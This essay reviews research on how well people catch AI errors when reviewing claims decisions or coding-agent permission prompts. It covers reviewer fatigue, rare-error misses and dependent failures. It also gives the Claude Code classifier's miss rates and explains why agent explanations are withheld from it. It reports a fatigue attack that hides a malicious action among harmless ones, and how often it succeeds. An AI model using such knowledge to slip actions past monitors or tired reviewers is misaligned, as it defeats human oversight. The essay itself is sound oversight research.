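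Programmers who fixed a fault spent nearly twice as long on the task as those who missed it, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8, and spent a larger share of that time not typing. Typing speed and the amount of cursor movement didn't distinguish the two groups. An employer who monitors clicks to check that reviewers are working may therefore be measuring the wrong thing.

### Showing the system's confidence

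A confidence score is easy to display and takes a second to read. It could help a reviewer decide where to look more closely, if the score is reliable or she learns to correct for its errors.

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn how an AI system's confidence relates to its accuracy. Their 200 participants saw the system's answer to a visual task and its confidence, and judged whether the answer was right. The system was right half the time. When it was overconfident, participants at first accepted 62 percent of its wrong answers, but after 50 trials they accepted 19 percent. When the researchers reversed the scores, so that high confidence meant the answer was probably wrong, 44 percent of participants failed to learn the pattern.

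The experiment made learning much easier than it would be at an insurer. Participants found out after every judgement whether they were right, while a claims reviewer may hear about a mistake months later on appeal, or never. The scores were also so informative that someone who used them perfectly could have correctly classified 97 percent of the answers as right or wrong.

Other results are mixed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people were more confident in their own decisions when the AI system expressed high certainty, but only by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reviews earlier research in which displaying confidence brought people's trust closer to the system's reliability but wasn't enough to improve the decisions that people and the system made together. It reports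 better decisions when calibrated scores were adjusted using prospect theory, a psychological account of how people treat risks and probabilities.

In one cited study, people did better when the system appeared more confident than it was. An insurer could be tempted to raise its system's confidence scores for this reason, but a reviewer who doesn't know about the change no longer knows how reliable the system is, and so loses some of the epistemic access she needs.

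The insurer selects claims for review partly by their low confidence. If nearly all 300 claims in the queue have scores between 50 and 65 percent, the score does little to help the reviewer tell them apart. A note such as "No date for the leak on file" would help her more, because she would know what to find out.

### Showing the system's reasons

An explanation might let a reviewer notice a bad argument, or it might only make a wrong answer more convincing. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a set amount. Everyone saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, and three of the four groups also saw a written explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

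The explanations didn't significantly change people's accuracy, although people given a neutral explanation followed the system more often than those who saw only the prediction. In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. This may explain why the extra reliance didn't make people more accurate, even though the system was right more often than not.

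*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. Participants were right 49.8 percent of the time after seeing the AI system's answer and 48.8 percent after also seeing an explanation, but the explanation made them more confident. In a parole experiment, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) found that explaining how fair the system's recommendation was did not significantly change how often people agreed with it.

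*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) has results that are less clear than its conclusion. Five groups of 25 people saw exam problems in mathematics and science, with answers from an AI system that was wrong half the time. The problems were too hard for most participants to check the answers. The figures below for wrong answers follow from the published accuracy rates.

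| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 61% | 53% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. But both raised acceptance of right answers much more than wrong ones, so they did give people some useful information. Arguments on both sides produced the lowest acceptance of wrong answers, which is promising, but a six-point difference between groups of 25 could easily be due to chance.

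Explanations seem more useful when they point to something the reviewer can check. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that explanations citing specific evidence from a quiz question increased appropriate switching between a person's answer and the AI system's by 12 percent. But links to evidence don't always change behaviour. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a display that matched each claim in a language model's answer to passages in research papers. People said they trusted the model less, but how much they relied on it didn't change significantly.

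Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three ways to summarise an agent's work, with 12 people reviewing finished tasks. The first was a flowchart of the agent's steps. The second attached screenshots to the agent's written answer. The third listed the task's requirements, marked which ones the agent had met, and stated the assumptions it had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, people judged it correctly 39 percent of the time with the flowchart, 52 percent with the screenshots and 65 percent with the list. Each display came with different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of the gap. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

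A later version of the list helped 12 people find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy. Those who missed an error were more confident than before. Reviewers may take a tidy list as a sign that someone has already checked everything on it.

Listing assumptions is still a good idea, because an assumption can be wrong even when every step looks sensible. In an earlier test, an agent had to compare the cost of annual aquarium passes and daily tickets for a family. It couldn't find the child's price, so in six cases it estimated one, and only three of the six people noticed. For the burst pipe, the reviewer would see a note on the screen that the payment is based on the assumption that the leak began after the policy did, and that no document in the file gives the date.

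## How often reviewers catch errors

A reviewer who has the right facts on her screen may still approve a bad decision, either because she doesn't see that anything is wrong or because she has a doubt and decides it is too small to stop the claim. These two causes call for different remedies.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no judgements, separates the two causes. It assumes that every decision looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer. Wrong decisions look more suspicious on average, but some right ones look worse than some wrong ones. Her *sensitivity*, written *d′*, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. Her *criterion*, written *c*, is how suspicious a decision has to look before she objects, measured from the midpoint between the averages. Two percentages are enough to calculate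 both:

*d′ = z(H) − z(F)*

*c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]*

*H* is the share of wrong decisions the reviewer objects to, and *F* is the share of right decisions she objects to. The function *z* turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 90 percent becomes 1.28.

| Reviewer | Wrong decisions stopped | Right decisions stopped | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
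| Ana | 90% | 10% | 2.6 | 0 |
| Ben | 70% | 2% | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Carla | 70% | 30% | 1.0 | 0 |

Ben and Carla both miss 30 percent of the errors. Carla has trouble telling good decisions from bad ones, so she may need a fuller file or more training. Ben can tell them apart as well as Ana can, but he objects only when he is nearly sure. Persuading him to object when he is less sure would help him more than training in recognising errors.

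### Why rare errors get approved

Whether Ben is too reluctant depends on how common errors are and what each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the share of decisions that are wrong, *M* the cost of missing a wrong one, and *N* the cost of objecting to a right one. A reviewer keeps the total cost lowest if she objects whenever the evidence is at least *β* times as likely to come from a wrong decision as from a right one, where

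*β = (1 − p)N / pM*

Suppose both mistakes are equally bad. If half of all decisions are wrong, *β* is 1, and Ana's criterion is the best one for someone with her sensitivity. If only 1 percent are wrong, *β* is 99, and she would make the fewest mistakes by catching 30 percent of the errors. To catch more, she would have to object to many more right decisions.

At the insurer, a missed error might cost 5,000 euros and a needless objection 50. With those costs, *β* returns to about 1 even when only 1 percent of decisions are wrong. Over 10,000 reviewed claims, Ana's original criterion would cost about 100,000 euros in missed errors and needless objections, while the stricter one would cost about 348,000. A reviewer who tries to be right as often as possible is therefore too lenient for the insurer.

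When targets are rare, people drift towards the stricter criterion without being told to. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for a tool among overlapping, half-transparent pictures. When the share of displays containing a tool fell from 50 to 1 percent, the share of tools people missed rose from 7 to 30 percent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

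*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion moved 1.8 standard deviations towards answering "nothing there", but their sensitivity didn't reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects and more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

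Radiologists also miss more cancers when cancer is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a breast screening service's normal work over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases, half of them with cancer, in a single session. Radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in normal work and 12 percent in the session, according to the trade article *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*.

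Particular kinds of error can be rare even when errors in general are not. In an airport screening game, players looked for 78 forbidden items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found those 30 items 27 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time. A claims reviewer who regularly catches inflated repair bills may similarly overlook the one forged policy document she sees in a year.

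The effect may be weaker at the insurer. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every answer whether they had been right, which teaches them how rare the targets are. A claims reviewer seldom gets such feedback. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no effect, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy. Nearly all this research is also about finding an object in a picture, which is only partly like noticing that a date in an invoice doesn't fit.

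How an employer should respond depends on why reviewers miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people and attributed most misses to wandering attention. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people sometimes get so used to pressing the "absent" key that they press it too early. If habit is the cause, giving reviewers a few seconds to take back an approval might prevent some misses, but it would do little for reviewers whose minds had wandered.

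### A dangerous command among the prompts

Anthropic tested how often people catch a dangerous command in a stream of ordinary permission prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

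Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 percent) blocked the dangerous command, with a sampling error of about two percentage points either way. Testers blocked about 17 percent of the commands that came early in a session and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. An automated check that Anthropic was about to make the default blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

Anthropic sells the product and published the study to explain why it was replacing the prompts, so it had an interest in a low figure for human review. The testers were working in an environment set up for the study, not on their own code. A developer who sees a command that would wipe her own project has more to lose and may recognise the directory. But she may also trust an agent that has worked well for her for months. An independent study of people doing their own work would be much better evidence.

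The fall from 17 to 5 percent looks like fatigue or habit, but some of it could come from differences in who reviewed the late commands. Testers who rush through prompts reach their 50th sooner, so careless testers may have reviewed a disproportionate share of the late commands. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers blocked harmless commands. Without that number, nobody can calculate their sensitivity, and the low catch rate could mean that they didn't understand the commands, had stopped objecting to anything, or weren't reading.

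Even so, 13.6 percent is very low for commands that Anthropic describes as clearly dangerous. The seller's interests would have to distort the result a great deal before the prompts looked like a reliable safeguard.

### What an approval rate shows

Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's prompts. That rate alone doesn't support Anthropic's conclusion that many users click without reading, and Anthropic accepts that most of the commands are probably safe.

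Suppose an agent asks permission to run 1,000 commands, and 30 of them are harmful. A perfect reviewer refuses those 30 and approves 97 percent. Someone who refuses 30 commands at random also approves 97 percent, but stops only about one harmful command on average. If only five commands are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5 percent, and a reviewer who approves 97 percent refuses at least 25 harmless ones.

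Reviewers can approve the same share of an AI system's decisions whether they review them very well or hardly at all. If an insurer's reviewers overturn fewer decisions than last year, the system may have improved or the reviewers may have given up checking. To find out which, the insurer needs to use cases where it already knows the right answer, and measure what percentage of the wrong decisions reviewers overturn and what percentage of the right ones.

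*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests watching for less direct signs of inattention. Reviews may get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or take no longer when the cases become more complex. A reviewer may also stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people can easily game a measure they know about. For example, a reviewer who knows she is being timed can leave a file open without reading it.

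### Following the machine's answer

Automation bias can make reviewers catch fewer errors, even when errors are common. A claims reviewer might see an invoice dated 3 May beside an AI summary that gives the date as 8 May, and assume she has misread the invoice.

To measure how much a wrong recommendation biases reviewers, an experimenter can give some reviewers only the file and others the same file with the recommendation. If 10 percent decide wrongly with the file alone and 35 percent do with the recommendation, the recommendation has added 25 percentage points of error. Counting only the reviewers who accept the wrong recommendation would overstate its effect as 35 points, because some of them would have made the same mistake without it.

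Some experiments seem to show very strong automation bias. In the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues, people accepted about half of the wrong answers, but most had little evidence of their own to weigh against the system's. The programmers whom Dissanayake and colleagues studied are a closer match to reviewers, because they could read the code. But no group worked without the automatic checks, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the faults the programmers would have missed anyway.

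Mitchell and colleagues review earlier research on how such mistakes happen, but ran no trial of their own. People agree with an AI system's decision more often if they see it before forming their own view. People also take shortcuts. Experienced developers overseeing coding agents tended to treat the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do, and to assume that code was correct if it passed its tests.

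One remedy is for the reviewer to record her own decision before she sees the system's. This prevents her from just adopting its answer, and any disagreement shows what needs a closer look. It takes longer because she has to work through the whole file even when the system is right. For the insurer, it makes sense on expensive claims and in random audits, but hardly on a 200-euro claim.

### Losing the skill to review

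A reviewer's ability to spot errors depends on skills she learned by doing the work herself. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) describes a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI instead of writing them. To notice a missing clause, she needs the feel for contracts that she gained by drafting hundreds, and she no longer drafts any.

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument about fading skills to AI agents, and claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that people who hand over demanding tasks get fewer chances to look for evidence, compare explanations and notice when something is odd. Newcomers may never learn the task well enough to judge it.

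Careless approvals can also affect the agent, because developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well and may use it in training. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries and simplified plans. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility and don't show it happening in a deployed agent.

The most direct clinical evidence on skill loss comes from a study of 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies at four centres in Poland, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology* in August 2025. Nemo Operans' *The Human in the Loop Has a Half-Life*, a blog post written by an AI system and therefore a weak source, calls this the first real-world clinical evidence that AI causes deskilling. The study is too small to show how much skill people in other jobs would lose. The doctors were also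 examining patients themselves with AI assistance, whereas a claims reviewer checks decisions that a system has already made, so she may get even less practice than they did.

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2026) followed cancer specialists who used AI at work for a year. Early gains in their work hid a gradual loss of expertise. This is a serious problem for any employer who judges an AI system by its first few months, because the loss takes longer to appear than the benefit.

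Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's adaptation to search engines doesn't show that they will adapt to AI agents. A search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent requires her to authorise actions in the middle of a plan she has to keep track of. This comparison persuasively explains why agents are harder to supervise. The paper also cites a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model, but the study didn't test whether anyone had become worse at catching errors. It is still unclear how fast reviewers lose their skill or whether practice restores it.

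### Fifty hours of review a day

If the insurer's system refers 3 percent of its 10,000 daily claims to reviewers and each claim takes ten minutes, reviewing them takes 50 hours a day. A reviewer who spends six hours a day on claims can finish 36, so the insurer needs nine reviewers.

| Share of claims handed over | Claims a day | Hours of review | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 17 | 3 |
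| 3% | 300 | 50 | 9 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 167 | 28 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 1,667 | 278 |

A small change in the system's threshold can therefore greatly change how many reviewers the insurer needs. If the insurer lowers the threshold and the share of claims sent to reviewers rises from 3 to 5 percent, nine reviewers will have about six and a half minutes for each claim instead of ten, and the approval log won't record the difference. Calling a plumber and waiting for him to find the invoice can easily take longer than that, so the reviewers will probably drop that step first.

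Users of coding agents have no employer who can hire more reviewers, and many of them remove the approval step. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. As of June 2026, about half of the people who used its command-line version had written a standing rule to let some commands run without a permission prompt, and nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to allow almost any command.

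### A model of a tiring reviewer

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) uses a simulation to study how many actions a system should send to a reviewer who gets tired. Turan collected 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. The paper counts 83 of the 125 actions as dangerous, meaning they need a person's approval or should never run. Simple rules and a language model give each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold run automatically, and the rest go to the reviewer.

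The reviewer's reliability *r* is the chance that she stops a dangerous action. It depends on *ℓ*, the number of reviews she has done so far:

*r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))*

*C* is her capacity, the number of reviews she can do before she starts to tire. With a capacity of 25, she catches every error in her first 25 reviews. Each further review lowers her reliability by two percentage points. At the 50th review she is 25 past her capacity, so her reliability is 1 − 0.02 × 25 = 0.5. From the 65th onwards it stays at 0.2.

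A dangerous action can get through if the system sends the reviewer too few actions and runs the dangerous one itself, or if it sends her so many that she is tired when the dangerous one arrives and approves it.

| Capacity | Best share to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions that pass at that share | Dangerous actions that pass if she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
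| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When the reviewer has a capacity of 25, the fewest dangerous actions get through if the system sends her 80 of the 125 actions. More get through if she reviews all 125, even though the system then runs none on its own.

These numbers come from a simulation, and Turan chose the capacity, the rate of decline and the minimum of 0.2 without fitting them to data from people. The result that too much review can reduce safety follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, as Turan acknowledges. The simulated reviewer also takes no breaks and starts out perfect. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17 percent of dangerous commands even early in a session, so real losses could be considerably higher.

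The order of the actions also matters because, in the model, a review can only harm later reviews. If the system could put the riskiest actions first, extra reviews at the end of the day would still catch some danger and would never make the total worse. An agent can't do this because it proposes actions as its task requires them, but an insurer can sort a queue of 300 claims every morning. Turan's warning therefore applies more to the user with the permission prompts than to a claims department that sorts its queue by risk instead of arrival time.

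Turan also measured how far reviewers agree on what is risky, and reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. However, the reviewers were three personas played by a language model, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. The pragmatic persona labelled 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one labelled 45 safe. The kappa reflects the effect of the personas' instructions, but it doesn't measure disagreement among people. The simulation uses Turan's own labels, and the majority of the personas agreed with them 74 percent of the time.

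If people do disagree this much, a catch rate depends partly on whose answers the tester counts as right. This is less of a problem when checking the date of a burst pipe than when judging whether an agent should have asked before installing a package.

An attacker could exploit a reviewer's fatigue by surrounding one malicious action with harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, when the system sends 88 percent of routine actions to the reviewer, the attack succeeds 40 percent of the time after 50 harmless actions. When it sends 26 percent, the reviewer stays alert until the attacker has used about 100. Sending fewer actions to the reviewer means the attacker needs more harmless ones, but after about 250, the attack succeeds roughly 80 percent of the time under either system.

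### Planted test cases

Airports already test their reviewers during normal work. Threat Image Projection, which many countries require, adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the screener spots it, the machine immediately displays a message saying it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training.

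*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted cases also make people better at finding real ones. In the first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, and a real T appeared in only 10 percent of the displays. The students found more of the real Ts when 50 planted Ts were added, each followed by feedback, and false alarms stayed rare.

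A later experiment with 32 people used two target letters, T and O. Planted cases raised the share of real targets found from 68.0 to 75.6 percent. An eye tracker showed that people inspected about the same number of letters as before, but looked sooner at those that resembled the target they had seen most often in the planted cases.

This makes the choice of planted cases important. In another of the experiments, some people were given planted cases that all contained the same target, either T or O. They got better at finding that target but no better at finding the other. An insurer that plants only forged invoices may therefore train its reviewers to find those while they continue to miss the new fault in the heat pumps. It would have to keep adding new kinds of error, including ones it has just learned about from appeals.

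Other results are less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the low-prevalence effect. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare targets, and these bursts also raised false alarms. Forcing people to answer more slowly didn't help. Becker and colleagues add other methods that failed in later research, such as showing people which parts of the display they hadn't looked at yet.

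Incentives may help a little. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal, though a target's frequency still mattered more than its reward. False feedback, such as telling people they missed a target when there was none, can also make them more willing to object. But an insurer that did this would be lying to its reviewers, who would then have good reason to distrust every later test.

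Even if planted cases didn't improve reviewers' performance, they would measure it, which an approval log can't do. Suppose the insurer adds five wrong decisions to the queue each day, which together take 50 minutes to review. After 20 working days, it has tested the reviewers on 100 planted errors. If they caught 70, their true catch rate is probably between 61 and 79 percent. If they also corrected 42 real errors on a typical day, the queue probably contained about 42 / 0.7 = 60, so about 18 got through. This estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If they are easier, more than 18 are getting through. The insurer also has to make sure that a planted decision never reaches a claimant, even if the reviewer approves it.

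### Breaks, rotation and practice

Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, shifts, and rotation between tasks or between work with and without AI. They also suggest having a missed test case trigger a break, a rotation, or retraining. They base these proposals on earlier research about fatigue and automation and didn't test them on people who supervise AI agents.

Turan's formula gives a rough idea of how much sharing the work could help, if its assumptions hold. With a capacity of 25, one person who reviewed all 300 claims would have an average reliability of 32 percent. If nine people shared the claims, each would review 33 or 34, and their average reliability would be about 97 percent. The real figures would certainly differ, because checking a claim for ten minutes is very different from clicking through a prompt. But the calculation shows that the total number of reviews matters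 less than how many each person does without a rest.

Rest won't restore a skill that has faded, so reviewers also need practice. Mitchell and colleagues propose that people regularly do the underlying task without AI. The insurer's random audits can provide this practice, because handlers decide ordinary claims without seeing the system's answer. At 100 claims a day, the audits take nearly 17 hours of staff time.

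New staff need a different mix of claims. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends giving junior staff tasks slightly beyond what they can already do. The AI agent would help at first, for example with templates, and then gradually help less. A trainee handler might start with simple water damage and move on to disputed burst pipes a year later. The proposal is sensible but untested, and it requires the insurer to give staff claims that the system could decide more cheaply.

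### Fewer and better-chosen cases

Sending reviewers fewer cases gives them more time for each one. If the system also chooses those cases well, a larger share of them will contain errors, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect.

In the earlier example, 60 of the 300 claims in the queue were wrong, or 20 percent. Across all 10,000 claims there were 157 errors, or 1.6 percent. By the formula for *β*, reviewers with Ana's sensitivity who adjust their criterion to make as few mistakes as possible would catch about 77 percent of the errors in the queue, which is 46 errors for 50 hours of work. If they reviewed every claim, they would catch 37 percent, or 58 errors, for 1,667 hours. That is 12 more errors for 33 times as much work. The example slightly favors the queue, because it assumes that people judge doubtful claims as well as ordinary ones.

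The insurer could improve on both results by telling reviewers what a missed error costs and judging them by that cost, so that they object more readily. If the agent stopped asking for approval of reversible actions, the user would see fewer requests, and a larger share of them would deserve a refusal. Nobody has yet shown in a trial with real users that this raises the share of dangerous commands they catch, but both the low-prevalence research and Anthropic's figures for long sessions suggest it would.

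A shorter queue of difficult claims also gives reviewers less practice with ordinary ones. An insurer that cuts the queue from 300 claims to 100 should therefore use some of the 33 hours it saves each day to have its handlers decide claims without seeing the system's answer.

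## How much a human check adds to other safeguards

An insurer rarely relies on its reviewers alone. It may also run fraud software, cap the sums its system can pay and hold transfers overnight. A reviewer adds to these safeguards only if she catches errors they miss, and her overall catch rate doesn't show whether she does.

### When failure rates multiply

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10 percent of wrong decisions, and a wrong decision goes out only if both of them miss it. It is tempting to multiply the two rates and conclude that 1 percent of the errors will get through. The correct rule is

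*P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)*

The last term is 10 percent only if the second reviewer catches the errors her colleague missed as often as she catches errors in general. A *dependent failure* is a failure of one safeguard that is more likely when another has failed on the same case.

Two reviewers can miss many of the same errors without influencing each other. Suppose 90 percent of the errors are easy to spot, and each reviewer misses 2 percent of those. The other 10 percent are skilful forgeries, and each reviewer misses 82 percent of them. Each reviewer then misses 10 percent of all errors. Even with the reviewers working separately, 6.8 percent of all errors will get past both, and nearly all of those will be forgeries.

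### The nuclear industry's formulas

Sandia National Labs' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1983), a guide for estimating how often plant staff will make mistakes, gives formulas for this. In the formulas, *k* is the chance that the second person fails when her failure is unrelated to the first person's. The last two columns apply the formulas to the two reviewers, with *k* at 10 percent.

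| Dependence | Chance that the second fails if the first did | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second also misses | Share of all errors missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *k* | 10% | 1% |
| Low | *(1 + 19k)/20* | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Moderate | *(1 + 6k)/7* | 22.9% | 2.3% |
| High | *(1 + k)/2* | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

Under high dependence, making the second reviewer more accurate hardly helps. If her own miss rate falls from 10 to 1 percent, the share of errors that both reviewers miss falls from 5.5 to about 5.1 percent. The insurer would gain more by giving her different evidence. If the first reviewer read the plumber's invoice, the second could call the plumber.

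Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, combine the five formulas into one. If *a* is the degree of dependence, the second person's chance of failing after the first has failed is

*a + (1 − a)k*

The values of *a* for low, moderate and high dependence are 5, 14.3 and 50 percent. Yang and Park point out that the handbook gave no documented basis for these values and recommended revising them as data became available, yet engineers have used them unchanged for more than four decades.

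Yang and Park estimated *a* from the mistakes of student operators on a simulated nuclear plant. Their estimates ranged from 20 to 100 percent across eight pairs of actions, but each rests on only one or two trials in which both actions failed. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, had already presented a different model in 2021, based on how a first failure changes the circumstances of later actions. The handbook's formulas are still useful for showing how much a safety claim depends on independence, but 5.5 percent is a rough figure.

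### Credit for an operator at a chemical plant

Chemical plants have to estimate how much a person reduces risk. A common method, layer of protection analysis, multiplies how often something goes wrong by the failure rate of each safeguard. If a tank would overfill once in ten years, the operator fails to respond to the alarm one time in ten, and an automatic valve fails one time in 100, a spill should happen once in 10,000 years. Because the rates are multiplied, the plant can count only safeguards that are independent of each other and of whatever caused the problem.

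HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the right action one time in ten. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and regular monitoring of all three, that rate may fall to one in 100 at best. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats any claim of a failure rate below one in ten as a claim about a full safety system, which must meet a stricter engineering standard. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) found that some companies did not let alarms reduce the estimated risk at all, while others let them reduce it by a factor of 100.

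Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, set out when a plant can claim the one-in-ten figure on expert judgement, without further calculation or data from the site:

- The operator has at least 15 minutes to notice the problem, diagnose it and act.
- Written instructions say when to respond and how.
- A critical or emergency response doesn't need several people.
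- The operator can see whether the action worked.

The plant must also train everyone who might be on shift and keep checking, for example through drills, that they can respond in time. The person who made the original error can't count as the safeguard against it, because the tiredness, distraction or lack of knowledge that caused it may still be there.

That last rule is awkward for the software agent because its user both gives the order and approves the command. If she typed "clear the old logs" forgetting that the log directory also holds customer invoices, she probably won't remember when the approval prompt appears. She can catch the agent's misreading of her order, but she is much less likely to catch her own mistakes.

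According to *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016), the regulator would also allow no credit for an operator who depends on the same sensor as the plant's control system, acts through the same valve as another safeguard, or has other demands on their time. A claims reviewer who reads only the AI system's summary is in much the same position as an operator who shares the sensor.

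Chambers also describes how tank filling changed after the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England. Before the explosion, the process relied on operators both to control it and to step in when something went wrong. Afterwards, it also had an electromechanical safeguard as the last layer.

Permission prompts don't qualify for the one-in-ten miss rate. Under HSE's conditions, a safety alarm should stand out from other alarms and have a simple, unvarying response that the operator has practised. Most of an agent's prompts are for routine commands, and a prompt for a dangerous command looks the same. Anthropic's testers missed 86.4 percent of dangerous commands, so an engineer who assumed a 10 percent miss rate would underestimate the harm getting through by a factor of almost nine.

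### What people caught that the classifier missed

Anthropic tested an automated check on the same dangerous commands as its 1,053 testers. The check is a *classifier*, a model that sorts actions into those to allow and those to block. Anthropic reports how much the classifier and the testers overlapped, so we can estimate what a person would add. The table is calculated from Anthropic's figures.

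| | People blocked | People approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The classifier alone missed 116 commands, or 11.0 percent. People blocked six of those, so 110 commands, or 10.4 percent, would have got past both. If the two had failed independently, people would have blocked about 16 of the 116, and 9.5 percent would have got through.

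People caught 13.6 percent of all the dangerous commands but only 5.2 percent of those the classifier missed. The proportion by which the catch rate falls is *a* in Yang and Park's formula. Here it is about 62 percent, between the handbook's levels of high and complete dependence. With only six cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 80 percent. It is even less certain if many testers saw the same few commands.

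This figure is calculated from two separate tests, and nobody has measured how a person performs when reviewing only the commands the classifier lets through. The classifier would already have stopped most of the dangerous commands, and a reviewer who sees fewer of them would catch a smaller share. She might also relax because she knew the classifier was there, which would lower the share further. A developer who knew her own server might catch more.

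How much a safeguard adds also depends on which one is already in place. Adding the person to the classifier cuts misses by 0.6 percentage points, while adding the classifier to the person cuts them by 76 points. To catch the six extra commands behind that 0.6-point reduction, someone would also have to review every harmless command the classifier let through.

### How the classifier decides

In its March 2026 version, the classifier was a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, actions that only read or search files skip the classifier, and so do edits inside the project, which the user can review later through version control. The classifier checks everything else, including most commands and web requests.

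The classifier reads the user's messages and the commands the agent wants to run. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker might have planted instructions. Putting this material back made the classifier worse in tests. Also removing the user's messages produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked things the user had plainly requested.

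The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast yes-or-no filter that is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model processes the same material again, this time with reasoning before the decision. An action is blocked only if both stages flag it, so the second stage reduces false alarms but increases misses.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Simulated data leaks missed |
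|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

In a session with 200 harmless actions, the filter alone would wrongly block 17, and the two stages together would block about one. When the classifier blocks something, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user makes the decisions again. If no user is present, the program stops.

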